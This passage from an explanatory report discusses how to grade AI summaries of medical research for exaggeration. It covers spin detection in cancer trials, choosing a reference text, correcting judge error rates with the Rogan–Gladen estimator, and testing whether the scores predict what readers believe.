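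They tested this with three GPT models on 250 cancer trials, 104 of which had failed on their primary outcome. The best model, GPT-o1, was right about 92% of the trials from the conclusion alone and 97% from the title and abstract. In ten trials, the conclusion misled it and the abstract corrected it:

- Six conclusions did not mention the primary outcome.
- One reported an improvement in a subgroup.
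- One mixed primary and secondary outcomes without saying which was which.
- Two correctly named the better treatment but did not say that it was the control, so they were unclear rather than misleading.

The method therefore raised a false alarm in two of ten cases. Nobody labeled all 250 trials for spin, so how much the method missed is unknown. It would miss any spin that makes a treatment sound better without hiding that the trial failed. Its advantage for a grading scheme is that it only requires comparing two parts of the same text, without expert opinion about the treatment.

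### Abstract, full article or study design?

Suppose the abstract of the nurses' study says "coffee prevents stroke", but the results section reports only an association. Whether a summary counts as faithful then depends on which of the two it is compared with.

| Claim in the summary | Compared with the abstract | Compared with the results section | Compared with what the design permits |
|---|---|---|---|
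| Coffee prevents stroke. | Same | Up | Too strong |
| The nurses who drank more coffee had fewer strokes. | Down | Same | Appropriate |

The abstract is the most practical standard for grading a summary because it is short, free to read, and often the only text the model received. But grading against it gives the first summary in the table credit for repeating the abstract's error.

A grader who reads the full article can notice when its conclusion ignores the primary outcome. However, an article often states the same finding several times with different strength, and the grader has to pick one version. The Cardiff team picked the strongest, which lets many summaries pass. Picking the weakest would penalize a summary for not repeating the most cautious sentence in the paper. For trials, the results section is a better choice because it contains the numbers and usually less interpretation.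 James and colleagues avoid the choice by comparing a claim with all the relevant evidence in the paper, but then the score also depends on how well the program weighs that evidence.

Study design is the only one of the three yardsticks that doesn't depend on the researchers' wording. It is also the hardest to apply, because trained reviewers often disagree about how strongly a study supports a causal claim. A simple rule, such as "no causal verbs for observational studies", would remove the disagreement, but some medical journals are moving away from that rule. In the *BMJ* editorial *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, Feeney, Islam and Kurth write that most journals used to discourage causal wording in observational research, while a few, including *The BMJ*, now decide case by case. Like Haber and colleagues, they think researchers with a causal question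 should say so. They also support reporting a causal estimate together with its assumptions, which a grader following the old rule would mark down.

A single score can't show both whether the model changed a claim and whether the claim was sound to begin with, so a grader should give two results. The five scales would compare the summary with the text the model received, and a separate flag would show whether that text overclaims. If the source overclaimed that "coffee prevents stroke," a summary repeating the claim would be graded as faithful and the source would be flagged. A developer would then know that a better summarizer has to do more than copy accurately. It could, for example, attribute the claim and describe the study design: "The researchers conclude that coffee prevents stroke, but they only observed what the nurses drank."

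### How detector errors distort a score

A program or model judge that applies the scheme will make mistakes that can badly distort the measured rate of exaggeration. Its sensitivity is the share of exaggerated claim pairs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of faithful pairs that it passes.

Suppose a model's summaries yield 200 claim pairs, 20 of them exaggerated, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

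| | Exaggerated | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Passed | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The detector flags 34 pairs, so the apparent rate of exaggeration is 17%, although the true rate is 10%. More than half of the flags are wrong, because faithful pairs are so common that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces 18 false alarms.

If θ is the true rate, the apparent rate p is

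p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here, that is (0.17 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.7, or 10%. With this detector, the apparent rate is too high when fewer than a third of the pairs are exaggerated, and too low when more than a third are.

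The correction makes the estimate right on average, but the estimate is still uncertain because sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from a sample of pairs that people label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this sample. If people labeled another 200 pairs and found the same error rates, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 21%. Scoring thousands more summaries would narrow it only somewhat, because much of the uncertainty comes from the human-labeled sample.

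The correction can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose 12% of model A's claims and 10% of model B's are exaggerated. Suppose also that the detector has a specificity of 0.9 for A but 0.85 for B, perhaps because B uses more unusual wording. The apparent rates would be 18.4% and 21.5%. If the grader measured the detector's accuracy only on A's summaries and used the same values for both models, the corrected rates would be 12% for A and about 16% for B, so B would wrongly appear to exaggerate more than A.

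*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data on exam questions. It measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. The correction divides by this score, so a low score magnifies any mismatch. Graders who want to rank models should therefore label a sample from each one.

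### Do the scores predict what readers believe?

Even a reliable, well-corrected scheme could measure something that doesn't matter. The most important test is whether summaries with more "up" marks lead readers to believe more than the source would.

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, show how to run such a test. They took 30 news stories that contained spin about drug research and rewrote each one without the spin. They randomly assigned 900 people, mostly patients, to read one version of one story and rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

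| Research in the story | With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early trials without randomization | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Randomized trials | 7.2 | 4.9 |

The experiment shows that exaggeration as a whole affects readers, but not which type is responsible. The rewritten stories had new headlines, less enthusiastic language and added warnings, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested in animals or cells are approved for patients.

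To validate the five scales, researchers would need versions of a finding that differ in one respect at a time. Some readers would see the original finding about the nurses, while others would see it with only the tense, the population or the causal verb changed. All would answer the same questions, such as whether the finding applies to retired men and whether someone who starts drinking coffee will lower their risk of stroke. Researchers could weight each scale by how much the change shifted readers' answers. They could then test whether the weighted scores predict the mistaken beliefs that a second group of readers forms from ordinary AI summaries.

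This would take many readers. Boutron and colleagues calculated that they needed 266 people per trial to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many people, and the effect of tense on lay readers may be smaller still.

Language models would be cheaper than these readers but a poor substitute for them. The models in Yun and colleagues' study reacted to spin nearly five times as strongly as the experts, and *Generics in science communication* found that chatbots interpret generics more broadly than laypeople. Weights based on models' reactions could therefore penalize changes that people barely notice.
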